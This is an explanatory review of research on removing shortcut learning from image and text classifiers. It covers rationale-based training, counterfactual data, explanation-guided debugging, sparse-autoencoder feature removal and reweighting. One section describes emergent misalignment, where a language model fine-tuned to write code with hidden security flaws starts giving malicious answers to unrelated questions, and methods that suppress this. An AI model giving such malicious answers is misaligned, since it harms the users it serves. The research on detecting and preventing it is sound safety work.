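KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from being equal. With four possible answers, a probability of 0.25 for each gives a loss of 0, while 0.97 for one answer and 0.01 for each of the others gives about 2.1.

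The other two objectives act on the attribution ẽ. Invariance scales ẽ to a standard length and then sums the absolute scores of all boxes outside the rationale, so it works much like the gradient penalty. Alignment rewards a high cosine similarity between e and ẽ, which reaches 1 when the two are proportional. (The published formula omits the minus sign that would make this a loss.) VisFIS adds all four terms to the ordinary loss, each with its own weight. Ying and colleagues tried several guided attributions for the full combination, and the plain input gradient worked best.

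Ying and colleagues used three datasets. CLEVR-XAI contains computer-generated scenes with exact outlines of the relevant objects. GQA contains photographs, and its rationales come from the program that generated the questions. Only VQA-HAT has rationales from people, who used a mouse to sharpen the parts of a blurred photograph that they needed to see. The table gives accuracy on the out-of-distribution test, for which the researchers changed the mix of question types.

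| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 36.8% | 31.8% | 28.8% |
| Labels, with random boxes hidden | 39.1% | 31.7% | 29.3% |
| VisFIS | 43.8% | 34.9% | 31.2% |
| VisFIS with random rationales | 33.3% | 29.9% | 27.5% |

VisFIS did best on all three datasets, but only with real rationales. Its gain was smallest on the only dataset with human marks. The gain was also smaller for a stronger pretrained model, LXMERT, which rose from 73.8% to 74.8% on CLEVR-XAI. When Ying and colleagues divided the CLEVR-XAI questions in three other random ways, VisFIS beat ordinary training by 2.4 to 3.4 points instead of 7.

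### What each objective contributed

Constraining attributions can work better than changing the inputs. When each objective was used alone on CLEVR-XAI, alignment, which constrains attributions, added 4.8 points to out-of-distribution accuracy, while sufficiency, which changes the inputs, added 4.1. Invariance added 2.1 and uncertainty 1.5. Hiding random boxes, with no rationale, added 2.3, so over half of sufficiency's gain may come from practice with incomplete images.

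Sufficiency was the objective most sensitive to what the rationales contained. Ying and colleagues gave random rationales to one objective at a time and real ones to the other three. Accuracy fell from 43.8% to 36.7% when sufficiency had the random rationales, to 39.6% when alignment did, and to 41.9% when uncertainty did. It rose slightly, to 44.2%, when invariance did.

The two input-changing objectives also need to be used together. Sufficiency alone raised the model's confidence when the rationale was hidden, measured as the average probability of its chosen answer, from 55% to 81%. Uncertainty alone cut that confidence to 4%, but accuracy on the rationale alone fell from 49% to 11%. The model had probably learned to give uncertain answers whenever it saw hidden boxes, because every training image with hidden boxes had called for one. With both objectives, accuracy on the rationale alone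 was 78% and confidence with the rationale hidden was 42%.

This is one form of a general problem with masking. A masked input looks unnatural, and a model can learn to treat it as a special case. The masking method also affects accuracy. In tuning runs that combined alignment and sufficiency, Ying and colleagues got 70.7% accuracy when they marked the hidden boxes with −1, 68.6% when they used zeros, and 46.1% when they shuffled the numbers among the hidden boxes.

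Masking also requires the shortcut and the evidence to be in different places. Cropping a photograph to the bird removes the water behind it, but not a blue tint that covers the whole photograph. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) found that training on the rationale alone changed behaviour more than constraining attributions did when the shortcut was separable, but had weaker effects for a colour cast. Some labels also have no rationale to keep. In HateXplain, a rationale-only copy of a normal post would be empty.

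### Plausibility matters only with faithfulness

Earlier researchers had assumed that training on rationales improves accuracy by making explanations more plausible. Ying and colleagues found little sign of this when they compared whole models. The correlation between a model's accuracy and the average plausibility of its explanations was 0.14, with a margin of error of 0.19. The most accurate model, the full VisFIS model, had less plausible explanations than the model trained on labels alone. The explanations' rank correlation with the rationales was 0.23 for the full VisFIS model and 0.29 for the labels-only model.

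Ying and colleagues then grouped about four million individual predictions by how faithful the explanation was, using sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Where explanations were highly faithful, the chance of a correct answer rose from roughly 12.5% for the least plausible explanations to about 90% for the most plausible. Where explanations were unfaithful, plausibility made essentially no difference. They conclude that agreement with human marks is a good sign only if the explanation is faithful to the model.

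That is a sensible reading, but the evidence is correlational, as they acknowledge. Easy questions might produce both correct answers and tidy explanations. They also tested whether measures of right reasoning, such as accuracy on the rationale alone, help predict which models do well out of distribution. Accuracy on ordinary test data correlated at 0.86 with out-of-distribution accuracy, and adding these measures did not improve the correlation (0.85).

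### One sentence, two kinds of edit

Text can be changed without leaving holes in it. *A Rationale-Centric Framework for Human-in-the-loop Machine Learning* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a positive film review in which the model had wrongly treated the title as evidence of praise. The semi-factual in the table comes from that paper, and the counterfactual illustrates what a human editor might write.

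| Version | Sentence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Soylent Green is a wild movie that I enjoyed very much | positive |
| Counterfactual | Soylent Green is a dull movie that I disliked very much | negative |
| Semi-factual | Gang Orange is a wild movie that I enjoyed very much | positive |

A counterfactual edit changes only the evidence for the label, until the label changes. The title then appears once with each label, so within this pair it doesn't predict the label. A semi-factual edit keeps the label and changes words outside the rationale. The title still appears only in a positive example, but the model is also trained on the same praise with the same label and without the title. This weakens the correlation between the title and the label, whereas a counterfactual edit cancels it. The advantage of semi-factuals is that a program can generate as many as needed once someone has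 marked the rationale.

### Counterfactuals written by people

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to edit film reviews so that the opposite label applied, while keeping the text coherent and avoiding unnecessary changes. Besides swapping adjectives, workers changed "is fantastic" to "is supposed to be fantastic" and put "realistic" in quotation marks to make it sarcastic. The training set had 1,707 original reviews and an edited version of each.

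The table shows accuracy on original and edited test reviews, for a linear support vector machine (SVM) and for BERT.

| Training data | SVM, original | SVM, edited | BERT, original | BERT, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 originals | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,707 edited | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| Both (about 3,400) | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| About 3,400 originals | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |

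The SVM trained only on original reviews did about as well as chance on the edited ones. It had given large weights to words such as "romantic" and "horror", which describe the genre and which editors had no reason to change. When the training set contained both versions, those words stopped predicting the label. BERT had much less of this problem even when trained only on originals.

Counterfactuals also helped on text from other sources. Compared with training on the same number of original reviews, training with counterfactuals raised BERT's accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on tweets and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews. One of the older neural networks gained 17 points on Amazon reviews, though another lost slightly.

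Kaushik and colleagues did the same for sentence pairs from SNLI, the collection that e-SNLI annotates. BERT trained on 8,300 pairs, most of them edited, scored 67.1% on edited test pairs, while BERT trained on 500,000 ordinary pairs scored 64.3%. On ordinary test pairs, the model trained mostly on edited pairs scored 73.5%, 4.3 points less than BERT trained on 8,300 ordinary pairs.

Editing is slow. Workers spent about five minutes on each review, roughly twice as long as labelling one took in the ER-Test timings, and about four minutes on each sentence. The whole project cost $10,778. Two people editing the same review also tended to change different things. On average, only about a quarter of the positions that either person changed were changed by both.

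### Semi-factuals made from rationales

Lu and colleagues wanted a method for very small training sets that needed less human labor. Annotators marked phrases of up to three words that supported the label. A program then made seven copies of each review, replacing 5% of the unmarked words in each copy with substitutes suggested by RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. Lu and colleagues trained another RoBERTa model on 50 reviews plus the 350 copies, and averaged the results over ten random choices of the 50 reviews.

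| Training data | Film reviews | Tweets | Film sentences (SST-2) | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 reviews | 88.6% | 77.3% | 79.3% | 91.5% | 89.6% |
| 50, duplicated to make 400 | 86.7% | 74.4% | 77.3% | 89.6% | 89.2% |
| 50 + 350 with any words replaced | 89.7% | 79.2% | 78.9% | 91.9% | 89.7% |
| 50 + 350 semi-factuals | 90.2% | 80.5% | 81.3% | 93.0% | 90.1% |
| 1,707 reviews | 93.2% | 71.2% | 80.2% | 93.7% | 90.3% |
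| 1,707 reviews + 1,707 human counterfactuals | 92.7% | 70.0% | 80.3% | 91.9% | 90.5% |

Semi-factuals beat random replacement on every test set, which suggests that protecting the rationale helps. But the differences are only 0.4 to 2.4 points, and some of the averages are very noisy, with a standard deviation of 9 points for training on 50 reviews and testing on tweets. As more copies were added, accuracy levelled off and then fell on most test sets at 1,150 copies, perhaps because the substitutes introduced new shortcuts.

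Lu and colleagues therefore added a step in which annotators inspect the phrases the model relies on. A program replaces the phrases they reject and adds sentences containing evidence the model missed. With 100 reviews and 700 such additions, accuracy on SST-2 reached 82.4%, and the rationales' share of the model's sensitivity rose from 43% to 57%.

They estimate that their approach is 28 times more efficient than human counterfactuals. Most of this figure comes from using 100 reviews instead of 1,707, since the time per review differed much less (184 seconds to mark one, 300 to edit one). But the counterfactual set was easy to match. Training on 50 ordinary reviews with no rationales came within about a point of training on the full counterfactual set on SST-2, Yelp and Amazon, and beat it by seven points on tweets.

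### Why human counterfactuals stopped helping

The last two rows of that table amount to a failed replication. Adding the human counterfactuals doubled the size of RoBERTa's training set, but the model gained almost nothing on new kinds of text and lost 1.8 points on Yelp.

The same happened with sentence pairs. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa on the 8,300 pairs from Kaushik and colleagues, and on random samples of 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs. Training on the counterfactual set gave no better results on MNLI. It did give better results than training on only the 1,700 original pairs the set was built from, so the edits helped, but no more than the same number of new examples would have. Part of the reason may be that the edited set was less varied. It contained 42,500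 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set, because an edited sentence repeats most of the original. If an edit takes as long as writing a new example, as some research suggests, there seems to be little reason to prefer editing.

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offer an explanation. Suppose there are two pieces of real evidence, r1 and r2, and a shortcut s, all equal to the label in the original data. An editor flips the label by changing only r1, so an original example (r1, r2, s) = (1, 1, 1) with label +1 becomes (−1, 1, 1) with label −1. Because r2 and s now appear with both labels, a linear model learns to ignore them and use only r1. The edit stops the model from relying on the shortcut, but also from using the real evidence in r2. If r1 is uninformative in a test example, the model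 cannot predict the label, whereas a model trained on the originals could still have used r2.

In one of Joshi and He's examples, two children are eating pizza. Changing "eating" to "drinking" turns a true statement into a false one and teaches the model to rely on the verb. But this edit teaches the model nothing about changing "two children" to "three children", and may lead it to ignore the number. Joshi and He prove, for a linear model with noisy features, that such edits do more harm than good if the edited evidence carries a small enough part of the signal.

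They checked this by sorting the human edits into types and training RoBERTa on one type at a time. The model trained only on edits that inserted words was 79.3% accurate on test edits of the same type, compared with 74.9% for a model trained on ordinary data. On edits that added or removed a negation, it was 55.0% accurate, compared with 69.3% for the model trained on ordinary data. Including more edit types in a training set of the same size improved accuracy on MNLI.

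Counterfactuals helped on MNLI only with fewer than about 2,000 examples. They made little difference to BERT (60.2% with them, 59.7% without) and harmed RoBERTa (70.0% with them, 73.8% without), which may already use the varied evidence in ordinary examples. They also made negation words a stronger predictor of contradiction, because workers often created contradictions by inserting "not" or "no". On test pairs where relying on this shortcut gives the wrong answer, accuracy fell from 57.5% to 49.6%. Huang and colleagues had found the same weakness.

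### Edits written by language models

If narrow edits are the problem, more varied ones should help, and language models can write them cheaply. *CORE* (Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues, 2022) uses retrieved, naturally occurring text to guide a language model's edits. It reports better out-of-distribution results than other kinds of data augmentation on sentence pairs and sentiment. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) drops the requirement that edits be minimal. Its looser counterfactuals worked better than human-written ones for sentiment in some settings. *CATfOOD* (2023) reports that model-written counterfactuals improved a RoBERTa model on five of six out-of-distribution question-answering datasets.

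The newer results are mixed. In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked three open-weight models to write counterfactuals in six languages. In English, 87–92% of the edits changed the target classifier's prediction for topic classification, but only 43–51% did for sentence pairs. Some of those failures may be classifier errors, but an edit that leaves the meaning unchanged enters the training set with a wrong label. Training on the edits had inconsistent effects on accuracy and robustness, and Wang and colleagues say imperfect edits limited the gains.

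Checking the edits before training may help. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) deals with opinions about one aspect of a product or service, such as the food at a restaurant. Accuracy on counterfactual test pairs was 62.8% without added data, 68.7% with edits from a simple prompt and 74.6% with validated edits, while ordinary accuracy rose from 87.2% to 88.4%. But those test pairs are the same kind of example that the method adds to the training set, so the 12-point gain is weak evidence of how well the method would work on text from a new source.

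## The case for finding shortcuts with explanations and removing them afterwards

People usually mark rationales or edit examples before training, when nobody knows what the model will get wrong, so much of that work may teach the model things it would have learned anyway. The alternative is to train on labels as usual, use explanations to look for a shortcut, remove it, and measure whether the model's behaviour has improved.

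An explanation used to find shortcuts only has to suggest something worth testing. If it is misleading, it wastes one experiment, whereas a misleading attribution in an explanation loss trains the model towards the wrong goal. For example, a gradient penalty doesn't remove the shortcut in tanh(10·x2), but changing x2 from 1 to −1 reveals it by flipping the output. The weakness is that nobody tests for a shortcut unless an explanation draws attention to it.

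### From many explanations to one hypothesis

The workflow starts with explanations of many predictions, because a single explanation may reflect an oddity of its example. Developers group similar explanations, guess which cue each group shares, and test the guess by adding the cue to some inputs and removing it from others. If the predictions change, they repair the model and repeat the test.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, carried out this process as far as the test. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.) They studied two image classifiers, a neural network and an older design called a Fisher vector classifier, both trained on PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of photographs of 20 kinds of object. Both did well on the usual test, including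 on horses.

They computed attributions with layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts from the output score and divides it among the units of the layer below, then divides those shares among the next layer down, and so on to the pixels. Unit i receives

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ

where Rⱼ is the share held by unit j in the layer above, and zᵢⱼ is the amount unit i contributed to unit j. If unit j holds a share of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2. Nothing is lost on the way down, so the pixel scores add up to the output score.

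Reading thousands of these maps would take too long, so Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped them automatically with SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis). It shrinks all the maps to the same small size, links those that look alike, and looks for sets of maps with many links to each other and few to other maps. Eigenvalues calculated from the links help estimate the number of sets. If the maps fell into four completely separate sets, the first four eigenvalues would be zero and the fifth would not, so a large jump after the fourth eigenvalue suggests four sets.

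SpRAy found four groups among the Fisher vector classifier's horse images. In one, the classifier used the horse and rider, and in another it used hurdles and other riding equipment. In the other two, it used a source tag, a small piece of text in the corner of the picture. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and nobody had noticed the tags before, although the dataset was widely used.

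When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the tag out of horse pictures, the Fisher vector classifier's score for "horse" fell sharply, while the neural network's hardly changed. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier changed its answer from car to horse. These edits are much better evidence than the maps because they show what the classifier does.

The neural network also had a shortcut. It accepted only square images, so the developers had padded the others at the edges, and in aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue. SpRAy produced a separate group of aeroplane maps that highlighted these borders, and changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had missed this shortcut when they earlier looked through maps for all 20 classes by hand.

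SpRAy probably works best for cues that stay in one place, since it compares maps position by position. The source tag formed two groups instead of one because it appears in different places in portrait and landscape pictures. A cue that moved around the picture might not form a group.

### Repair by balancing the data

*Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar, 2021) presents SPIRE, a method that deletes an object from many photographs and counts how often the model's prediction changes, without using saliency maps. The photographs come from COCO, a large collection in which people have outlined every object. When SPIRE hid the people in photographs that showed both a person and a tennis racket, the model's prediction about the racket changed 63% of the time. SPIRE applies occlusion to whole objects and averages the results over a dataset, so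 a developer reads one number for each pair of objects.

They had two reasons to distrust maps. In one of their photographs, the map suggested that the person did not matter, but the model stopped detecting the racket when they removed the person, and it still detected a racket when they removed the racket. They also cite research that questions whether such maps help people find shortcuts they did not suspect.

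Hiding a person leaves a grey box, which could itself disturb the model. But the model also did worse on unedited photographs without people, detecting 41.2% of rackets, compared with 86.6% in photographs with people. Some of that gap might come from other differences between the two sets of photographs, but together the two results make a good case that the model relies on people to detect rackets.

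Plumb and colleagues ran this test on about 2,700 pairs of objects and found 29 where removing the second object changed the prediction at least 40% of the time. One of these pairs was toothbrushes and people, even though people appear in 54% of all the photographs and also in 54% of those with a toothbrush, so counting which objects appear together would have missed it. Conversely, when they built small training sets in which two objects almost always appeared together, the model relied little or not at all on the second object in 5 of 13 pairs. A correlation in the data is therefore a poor guide to what the model uses, which is a good reason to examine the model itself.

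To repair the model, SPIRE adds edited photographs until the shortcut no longer predicts the label. Suppose 100 of 200 photographs show a racket, and 90 of those 100 also show a person.

| Photographs with | Original | Added by SPIRE | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racket and person | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Racket only | 10 | 40 with the person removed, 40 with a racket added | 90 |
| Person only | 10 | 40 with the racket removed, 40 with a person added | 90 |
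| Neither | 90 | 0 | 90 |

Afterwards, half of the photographs contain a racket, whether or not they contain a person. The signs of editing don't predict the label either, since rackets appear in half of the photographs with something removed and half of those with something added. A model trained only on photographs with people removed, by contrast, could learn that a grey box means "racket". An earlier method, which removed one of the two objects at random from each photograph, would leave a racket in 62% of the photographs with people and 33% of those without.

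The table below shows average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that is high when a model finds most of the objects and raises few false alarms. The balanced score reweights the test photographs so that the shortcut neither helps nor hurts.

| Task | Ordinary test, before and after | Balanced test, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Objects in COCO, all 29 pairs repaired at once | 64.1, 63.7 | 46.2, 47.3 |
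| Runway or street, where aeroplanes are the shortcut | 95.0, 92.8 | 48.9, 83.2 |
| Malignant or benign skin lesions, where coloured stickers are the shortcut | 78.3, 78.8 | 71.0, 76.4 |

The improvement is large on runways but small on COCO. COCO required many repairs at once, and Plumb and colleagues retrained only the last layer of the network. The repaired model also did better on two collections of photographs of objects in unusual situations, where its score rose from 38.9 to 41.3 on one and from 20.3 to 20.7 on the other. The skin result is less certain because too few images of malignant lesions had stickers, so the researchers had to test partly on edited images.

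Plumb and colleagues also compared SPIRE with five earlier methods, including the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues, on pairs of objects whose correlation they controlled. SPIRE raised accuracy on balanced data more than any of the earlier methods. Most of those methods did not help with negative shortcuts, such as a model learning that a cat in the picture means there is no tie.

SPIRE needs object outlines, which most datasets lack. A variant needs only labels for whether each photograph contains a person. It trains a linear classifier to separate the network's internal representations of photographs with and without people, then moves a representation across the boundary to "add" or "remove" a person. On the tennis racket task, this raised the balanced score from 79.9 to 81.0, compared with 80.5 from editing the photographs.

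### Disabling features that people reject

The final layer of a text classifier combines its learned features, a list of numbers, into a score for each label. In *FIND*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) let people switch off individual features. They used small convolutional networks with 30 features, each responding to phrases of two, three or four words. For each feature, they made a word cloud of the training phrases that activated it most.

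Ten crowd workers looked at each word cloud and chose the label it supported, or said that it could be either. If the majority's answer differed from the label that the network used the feature for, the researchers disabled the feature. The repaired classifier computes

p = softmax((W ⊙ Q)f + b)

where f is the list of features, W and b are the weights and constants of the final layer, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Q starts as a table of ones, and disabling a feature sets its column to zero. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues then retrained the remaining weights of the final layer on the original data and left the rest of the network as it was.

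They first checked whether workers could judge the features. They trained classifiers on only 500 restaurant reviews and ranked the features by the workers' ratings. Disabling the ten best-rated features lowered F1 substantially, while disabling the ten worst-rated raised it slightly. On product reviews, however, disabling the worst-rated features slightly hurt performance, so even those features contained some useful information.

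The test of shortcuts again used the newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity. Many features for atheism responded to the names of people who posted often, such as Keith and Schneider. About 14 of the 30 features were disabled based on the workers' answers. F1 then fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on newsgroup posts but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on web pages about religion, where those names are useless. A successful repair should produce this pattern, since the shortcut did help on the original data.

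The benefit was smaller where the shortcuts were less obvious. In a classifier for clothing reviews, workers disabled six features, including one that responded to phrases like "my 3 year old", which are common in positive reviews. Average F1 still improved on music, mixed-product and restaurant reviews. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues also tried the method on gender bias, with mixed results.

The workers needed no knowledge of machine learning and gave one answer per feature instead of marking thousands of examples. But this approach depends on the model having few features, each with a recognisable meaning, and BERT has 768 before its final layer. One feature can also respond to several unrelated patterns, some useful and some not, and switching it off removes them all. The method worked less well even on another small type of network, where the researchers suspected that their word clouds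 did not describe the features accurately.

### Finding readable features in a language model

Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to solve the problem of mixed features. Inside a language model, each word has a long list of numbers x, and single entries in the list (neurons) rarely have a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to approximate x as

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢvᵢ

where b is a constant and each vᵢ is a fixed direction. There are far more directions than neurons, but training pushes most of the amounts fᵢ to zero for any given word. The few directions in use often have a meaning that people can recognise, such as language associated with women.

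In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used these directions in a method called SHIFT to repair a classifier. They trained the classifier on top of Pythia-70M, a small language model, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender predicted the label perfectly. They then estimated how much setting each feature to zero would change the classifier's performance on these data. Running the model again for every feature would take too long, so they used gradients averaged over ten steps between the feature's actual value and zero, which give a better estimate than a single gradient.

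This left 67 features. The researchers looked at texts that activated each one and at the words it made the model more likely to produce. They judged 55 to be irrelevant to profession and set them to zero. As an optional last step, they retrained the classifier on the original biased data to recover useful evidence that the removal had disrupted.

They tested the result on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. In the table, "agreement with gender" is how often the answer matched the person's gender instead of their profession, so 50% means gender had no overall influence.

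| Classifier | Profession correct | Agreement with gender | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features removed, chosen using balanced labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen using balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

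SHIFT performed almost as well as training on balanced data, without using any examples of female professors or male nurses. Choosing which features to remove by human judgement worked as well as choosing them with balanced labels, and better for the worst-performing group. The researchers could not use SHIFT with neurons, because almost none of them had a recognisable meaning.

The experiment is less informative about finding unknown shortcuts. Marks and colleagues present SHIFT as a way to remove shortcuts that nobody knows about in advance, but they planted this one and judged the features themselves. Someone who did not expect gender to matter might also have found the shortcut, since so many of the features concerned gender, but a separate experiment would be needed to test that.

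Later work has automated the judging. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) describes a version of SHIFT that compares autoencoders on two models and uses a language model to decide whether features are interpretable. Scores before and after this filter had a correlation of 0.81, so the filter made only a limited difference. But this version selects the candidate features using information about the unwanted attribute, so it measures how well autoencoders isolate a known shortcut.

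It is less clear whether autoencoder features are better units than neurons in larger models. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares the two in Gemma-2-2B, which has about two billion parameters. For each of six tasks, the researchers removed the parts most important for that task and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing parts important for the other tasks. The two losses differed by 28.3% of the original accuracy for autoencoder features and 29.7% for neurons, so features and neurons were about equally specific to their tasks. In this model, the main reason to prefer features is that people can read them.

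### Blocking a direction during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a narrower dataset, can teach a language model more than its developers intended. When researchers fine-tune a model to write code with hidden security flaws, the model may start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions, which is called emergent misalignment. The effect doesn't appear if the training data present the same flawed code as educational examples. In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) treat emergent misalignment as a kind of shortcut. Every training example combines the task (flawed code) with a malicious persona, and the model learns both. This stretches the usual meaning of "shortcut", since the persona is something the model produces and not a cue in the input, but the repair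 is similar.

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) deals with this by removing an unwanted concept while fine-tuning takes place. Casademunt and colleagues introduced it in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (2025). They take candidate directions from inside the model, either from a statistical analysis of its activations or from a sparse autoencoder, and someone identifies the ones that represent the unwanted concept. If v is such a direction, scaled to length 1, the model's internal state h becomes

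h − (h·v)v

at each training step. With this part of h missing, the model can't lower its loss by using the concept, so fine-tuning has to find another way to fit the data.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues object that this removes the concept altogether, even where the original model used it for good reasons. Their alternative, GRASP, leaves the concept in place and blocks only new reliance on it. It also needs nobody to identify the concept. They fine-tune the model once in the ordinary way and look at the change in each table of weights. The persona pushes the weights in much the same direction for every example, while a varied task pushes them in many directions, so the largest single component of the change should be the persona. They then discard this model and fine-tune again from the start, subtracting that component from every gradient:

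g − (uᵀgv)uvᵀ

Here g is the gradient for one table of weights, and u and v are the output and input directions of the component.

The table shows results for a 32-billion-parameter coding model. Misalignment is the share of coherent answers to general questions that were misaligned. Task performance is how often the model wrote flawed code on request, which the fine-tuning was meant to teach. Task performance was 39.9% before fine-tuning.

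| Training | Who or what chose the direction | Misalignment | Task performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | no removal | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT, statistical analysis | people | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| CAFT, sparse autoencoder | people | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| Gradient subtraction, one pass through the data | labelled answers | 0.6% | 78.8% |
| Gradient subtraction, two passes | labelled answers | 3.3% | 93.6% |
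| GRASP, two passes | largest weight change | 0.0% | 86.2% |
| GRASP, three passes | largest weight change | 0.0% | 92.3% |

After three passes of GRASP, the model gave no misaligned answers and performed the task better than with either version of CAFT. But GRASP's automatic choice of which component to remove depends on the shortcut dominating the weight change. If the task is simple and consistent, the largest component may be the task itself. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not apply in that case, and suggest that an expert inspect the component before removing it. They chose datasets where they expected their assumptions to hold.

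They also tried a less artificial case, fine-tuning a small model on financial advice from Reddit in which right-leaning posts were over-represented. The estimated probability of a right-leaning answer on unrelated political topics rose from 0.336 to 0.473 with ordinary fine-tuning, and to 0.397 with GRASP. The quality of the model's financial advice fell from 1.69 out of 5 to 0.77 with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.99 with GRASP, so GRASP did less damage, but the model gave better advice before any fine-tuning.

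### Why a removed shortcut can return

The two rows for labelled answers in the table show a problem with removing directions. Misalignment was 0.6% after one pass through the data but 3.3% after two. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues think the model learned to represent the persona in new directions.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, observed this process directly. They trained an image model to tell land birds from water birds, using only pictures in which land birds appeared on land and water birds on water. To find the direction that represented the background, they pasted 64 birds onto both kinds of background and averaged the difference between the model's internal representations. They then added a penalty on the model's reliance on that direction. The simplest version is

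λ(v·∇s(z))²

where z is the internal representation, s(z) is the model's score for a label and v is the background direction. This is the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues, moved from pixels to a concept inside the network. It needs 64 birds on two backgrounds instead of marks on every training picture.

The ordinary model was little better than guessing on birds with the wrong background, and its accuracy in the worst group was 51.6%. Different versions of the penalty raised this to between 93% and 97.7%. To get these results, the researchers had to recalculate the background direction during training. When they kept the original direction throughout, the network's representation of the background gradually shifted to a different direction, where the penalty had no effect. Recalculating every 50 training steps kept up with this shift and raised worst-group accuracy from about 85% to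 95%.

Timing matters in video models too. *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares three ways to keep weight changes out of the directions a shortcut uses. Removing those directions only at the start let the shortcut form again. Removing them once after training also removed useful learning and lowered accuracy. Removing them at every step suppressed the shortcut and preserved accuracy. These studies suggest that developers should repeat the behavioural test after any further training, because a repair may not last.

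### Methods that need no explanations

Many methods reduce a model's reliance on shortcuts without using explanations. Most of them rely on rare training examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Suppose a shortcut agrees with the label in 950 of 1,000 examples and disagrees in 50. Giving each of those 50 examples 19 times the weight makes both groups count equally, so the shortcut no longer predicts the label. Developers who don't know which examples are the exceptions often train a weak model first and give more weight to the examples it gets wrong.

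InterpoLL is a more recent method of this kind. Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, first train a very small model, which tends to rely on shortcuts, and treat the examples it misclassifies as the exceptions. When they train the main model, they mix each ordinary example with a random exception that has the same label:

z = (1 − λ)·z_ordinary + λ·z_exception

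Each z is the model's internal representation of a text, and λ is a random number between 0 and 0.5. For example, suppose the real evidence has a value of 1 in both texts, while the shortcut has a value of 1 in the ordinary text and −1 in the exception. With λ = 0.25, the real evidence in the mixture is still 1, but the shortcut shrinks to 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, which makes the real evidence the more reliable guide to the label.

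The table shows average accuracy for BERT on three tasks: judging pairs of sentences, checking claims against evidence, and recognising duplicate questions. In the out-of-distribution tests, common shortcuts give the wrong answer.

| Method | Ordinary test | Out-of-distribution test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.8% | 50.7% |
| JTT (more weight on a first model's errors) | 86.8% | 62.2% |
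| DFR (last layer retrained on balanced data) | 87.0% | 62.8% |
| GroupDRO (training focused on the worst group) | 87.1% | 63.2% |
| InterpoLL | 87.4% | 67.1% |

These are large gains for little effort. InterpoLL took five hours to train on the sentence pairs, compared with four for ordinary training, and nobody had to mark or inspect anything. It raised accuracy from 62.4% to 75.6% on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to defeat rules about word overlap. In experiments by Stacey and colleagues, training BERT's attention on human highlights raised HANS accuracy by only 1.59 points. The two studies used different training data, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to collect rationales for this shortcut.

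Plumb and colleagues cite several image studies in which reweighting did worse than data augmentation or penalties. Methods that look for errors can also mistake a wrong label for a useful exception. When Korakakis and colleagues gave 5% of the training examples wrong labels, InterpoLL's accuracy on ordinary sentence pairs fell from 84.6% to 64.8%. Accuracy with ordinary training fell further, to 41.8%, a surprisingly large drop for so few wrong labels.

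Explanations are most useful when no training examples contradict the shortcut. The biographies that Marks and colleagues used included no female professors or male nurses, and Fel and colleagues' training pictures included no water birds on land. Reweighting examples cannot help in these cases, because every example fits the shortcut and the real evidence equally well. Someone has to supply the missing information, either by judging features or by showing the model what a background is.

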